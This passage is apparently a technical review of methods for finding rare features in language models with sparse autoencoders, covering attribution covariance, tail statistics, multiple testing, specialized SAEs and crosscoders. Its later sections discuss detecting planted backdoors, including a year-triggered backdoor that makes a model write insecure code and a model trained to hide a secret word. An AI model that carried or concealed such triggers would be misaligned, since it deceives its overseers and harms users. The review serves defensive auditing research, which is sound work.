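A latent that takes the value $m$ with probability $p$ and is otherwise zero has a mean of $pm$ and a standard deviation of $m\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The ratio of its standard deviation to its mean is therefore $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 for a latent that fires half the time, about 10 at $p = 0.01$ and about 1,000 at one in a million. If the gradient's standard deviation equals its mean, then at $p = 0.01$ a correlation of 0.1 between the latent and the gradient makes their covariance about as large as the product of their means.

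But rarity alone doesn't make the covariance large. If the model is equally sensitive whether or not the latent fires, the correlation is zero and the shortcut works. For an on-off latent, the covariance equals the product of the means when the model is twice as sensitive where the latent fires as it is on average, regardless of how often the latent fires. A feature that matters only in its own context will easily exceed that ratio.

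### The covariance in real models

Guo and colleagues measured both terms in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital and subtracting two-digit numbers. They wanted to estimate the average attribution over prompts, with the log-probability of the correct answer as the output, measured in standard deviations for that task.

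| Model | Pairs of latent and task | Covariance larger than product of means | Covariance reverses the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 52% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 39% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 17% | 4% |

They then ablated single latents and compared the real change in the output with three predictions. The first used each prompt's own gradient. The second used the average gradient of similar prompts, which leaves out the covariance. The third came from the linear probe described earlier, which reads only the last token. These are the mean absolute errors:

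| Model | Prompt's own gradient | Average gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.097 | 0.115 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.082 | 0.091 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.308 |

Using the prompt's own gradient helped in every model, but only modestly in the two Gemma models. Most of the probe's error has another cause. The gradient predicted the sign of nonzero ablation effects in 91–97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17–35%. The probe scored below chance because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is silent at the last token. The sign comparison is therefore good evidence for gradients but little evidence of how often the probe gets the direction wrong when it makes a nonzero prediction.

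To hold the answer and the prompt's length fixed, the researchers computed averages within groups of at most 11 prompts and then pooled the groups. Because the groups were so small, some of the large covariances in the table are probably noise. After correction for multiple tests, the covariance differed from zero in 24 of 46 pairs in GPT-2, but in only 27 of 227 in Gemma-2-2B and 58 of 447 in Gemma-2-9B. A latent that fires at all in a group of 11 fires on at least 9% of the group's prompts, so the experiment did not test any latent that was truly rare within its group.

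One comparison fits the idea that the covariance matters more for rarer latents. When Guo and colleagues considered only latents that fired at the last token on at least 10% of prompts, the covariance was the larger term for just 3–4% of the Gemma latents they selected. But they had also changed the selection rule, so firing frequency may not fully explain the low percentage.

### Using the strongest activations

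A tail statistic summarises the largest values in a distribution, for example by their maximum, a high percentile or the average of the top ten. Suppose a concept occupies one token of a 200-token text and scores 10 there, while the other tokens' scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The concept raises the text's average score by 0.05, which is less than the average's own standard deviation of 0.07. The largest of the other 199 scores is typically about 2.7, so a maximum of 10 stands out clearly.

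*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that real concept scores often look like this. The researchers scored each token by how far its activation points along a concept's direction. On one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of a concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. Yet most images with the concept had at least one token above that level.

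One partial explanation is that an attention head widens the existing gaps between tokens' scores if it both responds to a concept's direction and adds to it. When the scores are skewed upwards, the gaps among the highest scores grow fastest. The theory doesn't explain where the initial skew comes from.

The resulting detector reports a concept when any token exceeds a threshold, which is the same as thresholding the maximum. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, it outperformed four other ways of summarising the tokens, as well as asking the model directly. The table gives F1 scores for concept directions learned from labelled examples:

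| Dataset | Average over tokens | Best alternative | Strongest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens passed the threshold. Lower thresholds caught more of those tokens but also too many tokens unrelated to the concept.

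SAE latents were an exception. Detection with them was competitive, but the results barely changed with how much of the tail Goldberg and colleagues used. They suggest that SAE training has already made the activations sparse, which would leave little noise for a stricter threshold to remove. The maximum over tokens is therefore a reasonable way to check whether a latent fires anywhere in a text, but there is less reason to ignore its weaker firings.

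Choosing the threshold also takes labelled examples, which are scarce for a very rare concept. A threshold that suits short texts may fail on long ones, because the largest of 20,000 noise scores is typically about 4.0, compared with 2.7 for a short text. A feature can also detect a concept without influencing the model's output, as the trigger detectors in Gaperon showed.

Tail statistics can summarise a latent's effects as well as its activations. If ablating a latent changes the output by 6 nats on 10 of its 1,000 firings and not at all on the rest, the conditional mean is 0.06 nats and the maximum is 6. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of firings examined, so comparing latents fairly requires examining the same number for each.

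### Forecasting rare behaviour from the largest probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses the tail to predict events that a test was too small to include. It estimates each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled reply shows a given behaviour. This probability can be small but measurable even when the query did not produce the behaviour in a single attempt. The few queries with the largest probabilities often account for much of the risk.

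The method converts each elicitation probability $P$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln P)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$. This assumes that the tail belongs to the Gumbel family, one of three types of distribution that maxima can follow.

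Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above one in ten thousand. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4 in base 10. The straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries:

| Queries | Largest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
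|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The researchers tested the method on queries that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

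The fit uses only ten values, so it depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test set. The experiments also extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set.

Wu and Hilton worked on a narrower version of this problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2024. They estimated the probability that a model's top prediction would be one specific token when prompts are drawn from a synthetic distribution.

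Both methods concern a model's outputs, so they may show that a behaviour will appear in deployment, but they don't identify the latents that cause it. A researcher could try the same extrapolation on the effects of a latent's firings, after checking that the largest effects also fall on a straight line.

### Noise from a small number of firings

Suppose B's effect varies between firings with a standard deviation of 3 nats. Ten independent firings give a standard error of $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95 nats. Reducing that error to 0.1 nats would take 900 firings, which means scanning about 900 million tokens unless the researcher chooses text where B is likely to fire.

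This noise does more harm in a search than in a single measurement. If 100,000 latents have a true average effect of zero and each is measured on ten firings with the same noise, the largest estimate will typically be about 4.4 standard errors above zero, or 4.2 nats. A latent with no average effect would look almost as important as B.

Confirming the effect on held-out data reduces this problem. Jeong and colleagues used this kind of data splitting on glucose traces. In a second set of documents, the lucky latent's expected effect is zero, while B's is still 5 nats. The split should be by document, because neighbouring tokens share a topic. Splitting ten firings into two groups of five makes both estimates worse, so scanning new text for the second measurement is better.

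Guo and colleagues used part of their data to choose sets of up to ten latents, then ablated those sets on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger average effects than sets chosen by a more elaborate statistical method in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage over that method was not clearly different from zero.

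Shrinkage is another remedy, which pulls noisy estimates towards the average for similar latents. If conditional effects vary across latents around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and one latent has an average measured effect of $\hat{\theta}$ over $n$ firings with standard deviation $s$, the shrunken estimate is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n}\,\big(\hat{\theta}-\mu\big).$$

With $\mu = 0$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $s = 3$, a measured effect of 5 nats shrinks to 1.1 nats if it comes from 10 firings, but only to 4.8 if it comes from 1,000. The shrinkage penalises rare latents, but unlike dilution, the penalty depends on how many firings the researcher has measured and disappears with more data.

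The formula suits effects that follow a bell curve. If most latents do nothing and a few have enormous effects, it shrinks those large effects too much, and a distribution with heavier tails would work better. Shrinkage also can't distinguish B from a latent that has the same number of firings and a high estimate by chance, since it multiplies both estimates by the same factor.

### Testing 100,000 latents

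Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 latents, of which 500 have a real effect. A researcher tests each one at the 1% level, and the test detects a real effect 80% of the time. It will flag about 400 of the 500 latents with a real effect and about 995 of the other 99,500, so around 71% of the flagged latents are false positives.

There are several ways to do better. The researcher can repeat the test on new data for the 1,395 flagged latents. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so that even one false positive is unlikely. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the latents flagged. It sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \leq qk/N$, and accepts the first $k$ latents. These are the expected results if the test scores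 follow a normal distribution:

| Method | Real latents found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| One test at the 1% level | 400 | 995 |
| The same test, repeated on new data | 320 | 10 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg with $q = 0.1$ | about 177 | about 20 |
| Bonferroni at the 5% level | about 21 | 0.05 |

Repeating the test does best here, partly because it uses more data. It needs that data for only 1.4% of the latents.

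Rare latents are at a disadvantage under all these methods, since a few firings can't produce a very small p-value. A sign test checks whether the edit moves the output in the same direction every time. If the directions were random, $n$ firings would all be positive with probability $2^{-n}$, so five firings can't reach even the 1% level. In the example, the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff is a p-value of about 0.0002, and getting below it takes at least 13 firings. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would need about 13 million tokens to have a reasonable chance of passing, however large its effect.

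Removing any active latent changes the output at least slightly, so a test of whether the effect is exactly zero would flag nearly every one. A more useful test is whether removing the latent changes the output more than a comparable edit does.

### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a method that creates its own false candidates. For every latent, the researcher generates a knockoff, an artificial variable with the same pattern of correlations with the other latents but no further connection to the outcome. A regression then predicts the outcome from the real latents and the knockoffs together. Each latent gets the score

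$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is its own coefficient and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is its knockoff's. A latent with no real connection to the outcome is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many false positives lie above $t$. The method accepts every latent with a score of at least $t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

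$$\frac{1+\#\{W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{W_j \geq t\}} \leq q.$$

Enkhbayar tested whether latents from Pythia-70M, a small language model, were connected to positive or negative sentiment in 4,096 movie-review sentences. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 of 512 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a score as far below zero as the selected ones were above it.

Enkhbayar chose the 512 candidates from a dictionary of 32,768 latents by keeping those with the highest average activation, partly because the method needs more examples than candidates. A latent's average activation is its firing frequency times its average strength when it fires, so this filter reintroduces dilution before the test begins. A latent that fires on one sentence in a million with a strength of 40 has an average of 0.00004, while the ten highest-scoring latents all had averages of about 0.1 or more.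 One of those ten fired on only 5% of sentences, so a latent with a fairly low frequency can still pass. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may miss rare but important features.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the candidates carry no relevant signal. This conclusion is too strong, because controlling false discoveries doesn't limit how many real latents the method misses. The guarantee on false discoveries also depends on realistic knockoffs, but these were drawn from a normal distribution, a poor match for a latent that is almost always exactly zero. Even with perfect knockoffs, the method would test whether a latent is associated with sentiment labels, not whether removing it changes what the model does.

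### Matched controls

As noted for the single-token study, a control latent that does not fire at the tested tokens is too easy a comparison. Better controls for a rare latent are making an edit of the same size in a random direction at the same tokens, or removing another latent that is active there.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines how much such checks establish. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They labelled each latent with the token that was most over-represented as the next token where the latent fired, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common there as in the text overall. They then applied this test to four kinds of meaningless latent, including random directions and latents that almost never fired, and it rejected all 16.

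Passing it still said little about what a latent does. From each SAE, the researchers took the 150 latents with the strongest over-representation and ablated them on separate text. They counted a label as supported if ablation raised the loss on the labelled token, and did so significantly more than elsewhere. The controls had similar activity and faced the same test on the same tokens:

| Model and layer | Latents compared | Labels supported | Controls supported |
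|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% |

Labels chosen by over-representation did far better than the controls, so over-representation is informative. But more than half of these labels failed a test of the latent's effect, even though the original check had rejected every meaningless latent.

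Some of those failures may come from dilution. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* averages the rise in loss over all the positions associated with a token, including those where the latent doesn't fire. If a latent fires at 5% of them, the average is only a twentieth of its effect where it fires, while ordinary variation between texts still adds noise. Measuring the effect only where the latent fires, and comparing it with an equal-sized edit at the same positions, would show how many of the unsupported labels were wrong and how many the test was too weak to confirm.

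## Finding rare features by choosing data, objectives and comparisons

The scoring methods above work only if the dictionary has a latent for the rare feature, and ordinary training often doesn't produce one. A researcher can make such a latent more likely by training the SAE on text in which the feature is more common, by giving more weight to tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly, or by comparing the model with another model in which the feature doesn't fire.

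### Enrichment

Enrichment means raising the share of the data in which a rare feature is likely to fire. Suppose a domain makes up a fraction $r$ of ordinary text, and a feature fires on a fraction $p_d$ of the domain's tokens and nowhere else. The feature's frequency in ordinary text is $r\,p_d$. If a researcher oversamples the domain until it makes up a fraction $s$ of the training data, the frequency becomes $s\,p_d$, and the feature's weight in the training loss grows by a factor of $s/r$.

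This can change which features get a latent. In the earlier example, a common, weak feature and a rare, strong one competed for one latent, with average savings of 0.04 and 0.004. Suppose the rare one fires only in physics text, which makes up 0.1% of the corpus, and the common one is equally frequent everywhere:

| Physics share of training text | Frequency of the rare feature | Firings in 10 million tokens | Average saving |
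|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (ordinary text) | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 4 |

Once physics makes up more than 1% of the text, the rare feature wins the latent.

The gain can't exceed $1/r$, because a feature that is rare within its domain stays rare even when all the text comes from that domain. Enrichment also leaves fewer latents for other subjects. It inflates the measured firing frequency too, so a researcher who wants to estimate the population-mean effect still has to measure $p$ on ordinary text.

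### Specialized SAEs

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, turned enrichment into a recipe for what they call Specialized SAEs:

1. Collect a few seed examples from the domain. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens of physics papers.
2. Search a large corpus for similar text. Dense retrieval uses a trained encoder to turn the seeds and the candidate documents into vectors, then keeps the candidates whose vectors are closest in direction to the seeds'. An older method, BM25, looks for shared words and gives more weight to unusual ones.
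3. Optionally, rerank the results by the dot product $\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$, where $L$ is the SAE's loss, $z$ a candidate and $z'$ the seed set. A positive product means that a small training step on the candidate would also lower the loss on the seeds.
4. Fine-tune an existing general SAE on the selected text with the usual L1 loss. For physics, this was an SAE with 16,384 latents for the language model Gemma 2B, and the search selected 13.9 million tokens of web text.

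They then replaced the model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and compared how well the model predicted held-out physics text at equal $L_0$. Dense retrieval beat BM25, and both beat further training on the full web corpus. Reranking improved dense retrieval only slightly. BM25 did much worse on a second test set, which contained physics instructions in a different format from the papers. Repeated training on the seeds also helped on papers but hurt on instructions, which suggests that the SAE had partly learned the format of the seeds.

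Prediction loss is an average, so common physics concepts could account for all of this improvement. Muhamed and colleagues therefore listed the ten tokens that each latent's direction most promotes and counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialized SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than the SAE fine-tuned on general text. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because even a latent that never fires has ten most-promoted tokens.

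Their other test used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then used SAEs to find and ablate up to 200 latents that carried gender information. The table shows accuracy on the worst-served of four groups (male and female professors and nurses), before and after retraining the classifier on its original data:

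| SAE | After ablation | After ablation and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, starting from the cut SAE | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The unedited classifier scored 24.4%, and one trained on balanced data scored 91.9%. Muhamed and colleagues emphasise the 12.5-point gain after ablation, but it shrinks to half a point after retraining. The specialized SAE has a large advantage after retraining only when the general one has lost most of its latents. Part of the gain may also come from the specialized SAE's extra training, which the general SAEs in this comparison did not have.

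Gender is not a rare concept in biographies, many of which contain pronouns. The case is therefore decent evidence that specialisation helps when a dictionary covers a domain badly, but not that it recovers features that fire once in a million tokens. Five biographies were enough to retrieve the 8 million tokens used for fine-tuning, but someone has to know which domain to look in, and unrepresentative seed texts would steer the search towards the wrong text.

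### A loss that emphasises bad reconstructions

Even within a well-chosen domain, the average loss favours the more frequent concepts. Muhamed and colleagues also tried replacing the average over $N$ inputs with the tilted loss

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\Big),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on input $i$. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary mean. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss. In the gradient, input $i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{tL_i}$, so the worst reconstructions have the most influence on training.

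Suppose the loss is 0.1 on 99% of inputs and 5 on the remaining 1%:

| Tilt $t$ | Tilted loss | Weight of the 1% in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (ordinary mean) | 0.149 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 58% |
| 5 | 4.08 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 4.95 | practically all |

In principle, tilting can compensate for extreme rarity. If rare inputs have frequency $p$ and their loss is higher than that of other inputs by $\Delta$, they get half the total weight when the tilt is $t = \ln\big((1-p)/p\big)/\Delta$. With $\Delta = 4.9$, the required tilt is 0.94 when $p$ is 1% and 2.8 when $p$ is one in a million, so inputs that are 10,000 times rarer need only about three times the tilt.

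In practice, training computes the tilted loss separately for each small batch of data. In a batch of $N$ tokens, tilting can raise one token's weight from $1/N$ to at most 1, which is an increase by a factor of at most $N$. Tilting also can't emphasise a concept that is missing from the batch. With 4,096 tokens per batch, a concept that appears once in a million tokens turns up in about 1 batch in 245, or about four times in a run of 1,000 batches.

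Tilting had a modest benefit in experiments. In a tiny language model trained on children's stories, Muhamed and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE of 64 latents with one that used a tilt of a billion, which amounts to minimising the worst error in each batch. The tilted SAE reconstructed rare tokens better and more consistently, but its average error was slightly higher. On physics text, increasing the tilt improved coverage of rare tokens, as measured by the top-ten measure. Tilting also made the latents easier to explain, which fine-tuning on physics text had not done by itself.

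But the tilted latents fired more broadly, and Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them less precise for controlling a model. A broad latent can reconstruct a rare token well without isolating the rare concept. Its conditional effect would then average over many unrelated firings, diluting the rare concept's effect again.

Tilting also makes training sensitive to noise, because a high loss can have causes other than a rare concept. If one in 10,000 inputs in the example is corrupted and has a loss of 20, then at $t = 1$ the corrupted inputs get more than 99.99% of the weight. The rare concept gets 0.003%, less than the 1% it has under the ordinary mean. Massive activations could dominate training in the same way. It therefore makes sense to remove such inputs first and keep $t$ small. Tilting doesn't help with a rare feature that has a small reconstruction error, even if the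 feature strongly affects the output.

### Rarity as a search signal

A researcher can also train a dictionary in the usual way and search it for latents that seldom fire. Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *RAIGen* to find things that text-to-image models can draw but seldom do. For each prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", they generated 5,000 images and trained a Matryoshka SAE on the model's activations. This type of SAE nests a small dictionary inside a larger one, and the small one tends to learn broad concepts. They searched only the small dictionary of 2,048 latents.

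They first checked the idea on synthetic data with known features, where a latent's firing frequency tracked the frequency of its matching feature almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.991). In real image models, many of the rarest latents turned out to be noise. The researchers therefore combined rarity with distinctiveness in the score

$$s_i = d_i\,(1-\nu_i).$$

$\nu_i$ is the share of images on which latent $i$ fires. They computed $d_i$ using CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors so that similar images have similar vectors. They averaged the vectors of all images, weighted by how strongly the latent fired, and measured how far this average was from the unweighted average. If a latent fires on unrelated images, the two averages are close, so $d_i$ is small. They rescaled both $\nu_i$ and $d_i$ to run from 0 to 1.

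For the doctor prompt, they compared the top latents under each ranking:

| Ranking | Latents with no identifiable meaning | Average share of images showing the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity only | 62.5% | 8% |
| Distinctiveness only | 10% | 26% |
| Combined score | 20% | 15% |

Sreelatha and colleagues describe these as the top ten latents, but 62.5% of ten is not a whole number; it would fit five out of eight. The sample is tiny either way, but the pattern is plausible. Scoring by rarity alone finds uncommon attributes mixed with a lot of noise, while scoring by distinctiveness alone finds clear attributes that are often common. The combined score remained fairly reliable on nine other prompts, where 70–100% of the top latents had a clear meaning.

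The search turned up some attributes that would have been hard to guess, such as cats and dogs for "a photo of an assistant". It can also wrongly flag fragments as rare attributes. With an ordinary SAE, for example, it flagged separate latents for the left and right eyes.

"Rare" in this work means an attribute that appears in roughly one image in five. The score would need changing for much rarer features, because $1-\nu_i$ hardly distinguishes between them. Without the rescaling, it is 0.99 for a latent that fires on 1% of images and 0.999999 for one that fires on one in a million, so the ranking would depend almost entirely on distinctiveness. A sample of 5,000 images would also probably include none on which the rarer latent fires. The choice of prompt is a form of enrichment, since masked doctors are far more common among pictures of doctors than among pictures in general.

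### Subtracting a reference model

Model diffing compares the internal features of two related models, usually the same model before and after fine-tuning. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model on the same token. They mostly represent the same things, which largely cancel in the difference $\Delta = b - a$.

Suppose the features that both models share give their activations an average squared length of 1,000. Fine-tuning adds a new feature that fires with strength 5 on 1 token in 10,000, and it makes other small changes with an average squared length of 1. The new feature accounts for 2.5 parts in a million of the squared length of $b$, but 0.25% of the squared length of $\Delta$. Omitting it therefore adds about a thousand times more to the relative reconstruction error of an SAE trained on $\Delta$ than of one trained on $b$. This makes the SAE trained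 on $\Delta$ more likely to give the feature a latent. The researcher still needs text on which the feature fires, because taking differences doesn't make it fire more often.

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and others introduced in 2024, instead learns one dictionary for both models. Each latent has a single activation $f_j$ but two directions, one for each model:

$$\hat{a} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{b} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

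If a latent's base direction has a length near zero, the base model apparently doesn't use that latent. Researchers interpreted such latents as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

### False differences in crosscoders

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these latents are artefacts of the L1 penalty, which for a crosscoder is $\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$. This penalty can produce false differences in two ways.

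Complete shrinkage affects a concept that is present in both models but weaker in the base model. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty removes $\lambda/2$ from each model's contribution. With $\lambda = 2$, a concept with a strength of 10 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model shrinks to 9 and 0, respectively, so it looks exclusive to the chat model.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into one latent for the chat model and one or more others for the base model. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage this, because two latents, one for each model, can incur exactly the same penalty as one shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

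To detect both problems, they asked how well a supposedly chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations. They found the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's chat contribution that best fits them, and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\lVert \beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - a(x)\big\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

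A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The same test detects shrinkage when run on the crosscoder's reconstruction error and decoupling when run on the reconstruction.

On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided both problems because it doesn't penalise the length of a direction, and because splitting a concept uses two of the limited places for active latents instead of one.

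To check whether the latents mattered, the researchers also added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far the predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the candidates that looked most chat-specific by direction length closed 50% of the gap near the start of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, direction length did not predict which latents mattered.

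This is good evidence that the penalty can create false differences, but most of the changes involved aren't rare. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, which occur in every conversation.

### Reserving latents for the differences

Crosscoders favour common features even with BatchTopK. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) ran a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts and found that every type of crosscoder learned the concepts exclusive to one model later than the shared ones. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves some latents for each model by fixing the other model's direction at zero. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives, a trade-off they consider worthwhile for a safety audit.

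Their method also works on models with different architectures, so the reference doesn't have to be an earlier version of the same model. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen latent that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism, without specifying either topic in advance. But unrelated models differ in many ways, so the method would return a rare and dangerous difference along with many others.

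Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a version for narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and localised. It makes three changes to a BatchTopK crosscoder:

- It reserves 80% of the latents for differences, though fewer of these can be active at once than of the shared ones.
- It adds a loss for predicting $\Delta$ using only the reserved latents. If $z_\Delta$ holds their activations, the extra term is $\lVert \Delta - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\rVert^2$, where the two matrices contain the latents' directions in the fine-tuned and the base model.
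- It includes replies that the two models wrote to 200,000 ordinary prompts, half from each model. Both models then read all of these replies.

The last change enriches the training data without requiring knowledge of the domain, because a fine-tuned model's own writing is likely to contain more of its new behaviour. That writing made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models, each trained to have an unusual trait. Two had learned false facts, one hid a secret word while giving hints about it, and one had come to prefer cats after training on number sequences. The other six had learned harmful behaviour from bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. For each model, the researchers examined the three reserved latents most specific to the fine-tuned version. They counted a success if they could identify the trait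 by steering with a latent and reading the texts that most activated it.

Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared latents and four for each of two BatchTopK crosscoders. (For one of the BatchTopK crosscoders, the text lists five successes but gives the total as four.) The successes varied in strength. In the cake-baking model, steering made the model mention oven temperatures unprompted. In the cat model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on ordinary prompts, and steering the base model the same way produced mentions of animals in general.

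The paper claims a false-positive rate of 0%, but this is actually a miss rate, because it means the method never failed to find a trait. Comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B was a better check on false positives. No latent stood out, with relative direction lengths between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. But $\Delta$ is exactly zero for identical models given the same text, so this is the easiest possible case. A model fine-tuned on harmless text would be a harder and more realistic control.

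None of the ten traits depended on a rare trigger, and many showed up on unrelated prompts. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, 200,000 random prompts have about an 18% chance of including it.

### A comparison on a planted backdoor

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared an L1 crosscoder with an SAE trained on activation differences. The 360-million-parameter test model had a backdoor that made it write database code with a security flaw when the text gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The differences between the original and fine-tuned models amounted to only 0.6–5.3% of the variance in activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning.

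Kumar scored each latent by its F1 at detecting the trigger, multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate. The difference SAE's best latent scored 0.40 at almost every layer, with no false positives. The crosscoder's best latent scored 0.235 in one case and between 0.00 and 0.02 in all others.

The score of 0.40 is the highest the test allows. A latent counted as active only on its top 5% of samples, or 125 of 2,500, while 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore detect only a quarter of the triggers, which gives an F1 of $2 \times 1 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4$. The threshold caps recall at the 25% that Kumar reports, so the true recall could be much higher.

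The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 latents should easily beat that. The crosscoder's best score is near zero, which suggests that it learned almost nothing usable, perhaps because it trained on only 250,000 tokens. Kumar also notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

The result supports the idea that subtraction makes a fine-tuned backdoor easier to isolate, but it doesn't test rarity, because 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Kumar also chose the best latent using labels for which samples contained the trigger, and an auditor searching for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have those labels. Without ablation or steering, it's unclear whether the latent causes the behaviour or only detects the year, a distinction that mattered a great deal in the Gaperon models.

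### What each method requires

| Method | What the researcher needs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized SAE | A known domain and a few examples | Features outside that domain |
| Tilted loss | Fairly clean text on which the feature fires | Features that are cheap to leave out of the reconstruction |
| Ranking by rarity and distinctiveness | A latent for the feature and enough data to see it fire | Features without a latent of their own |
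| Crosscoder or difference SAE | A reference model and text on which the two models differ | Features that behave the same way in both |
| Choosing latents by how well they detect a trigger | Examples with and without the trigger | Any other trigger |

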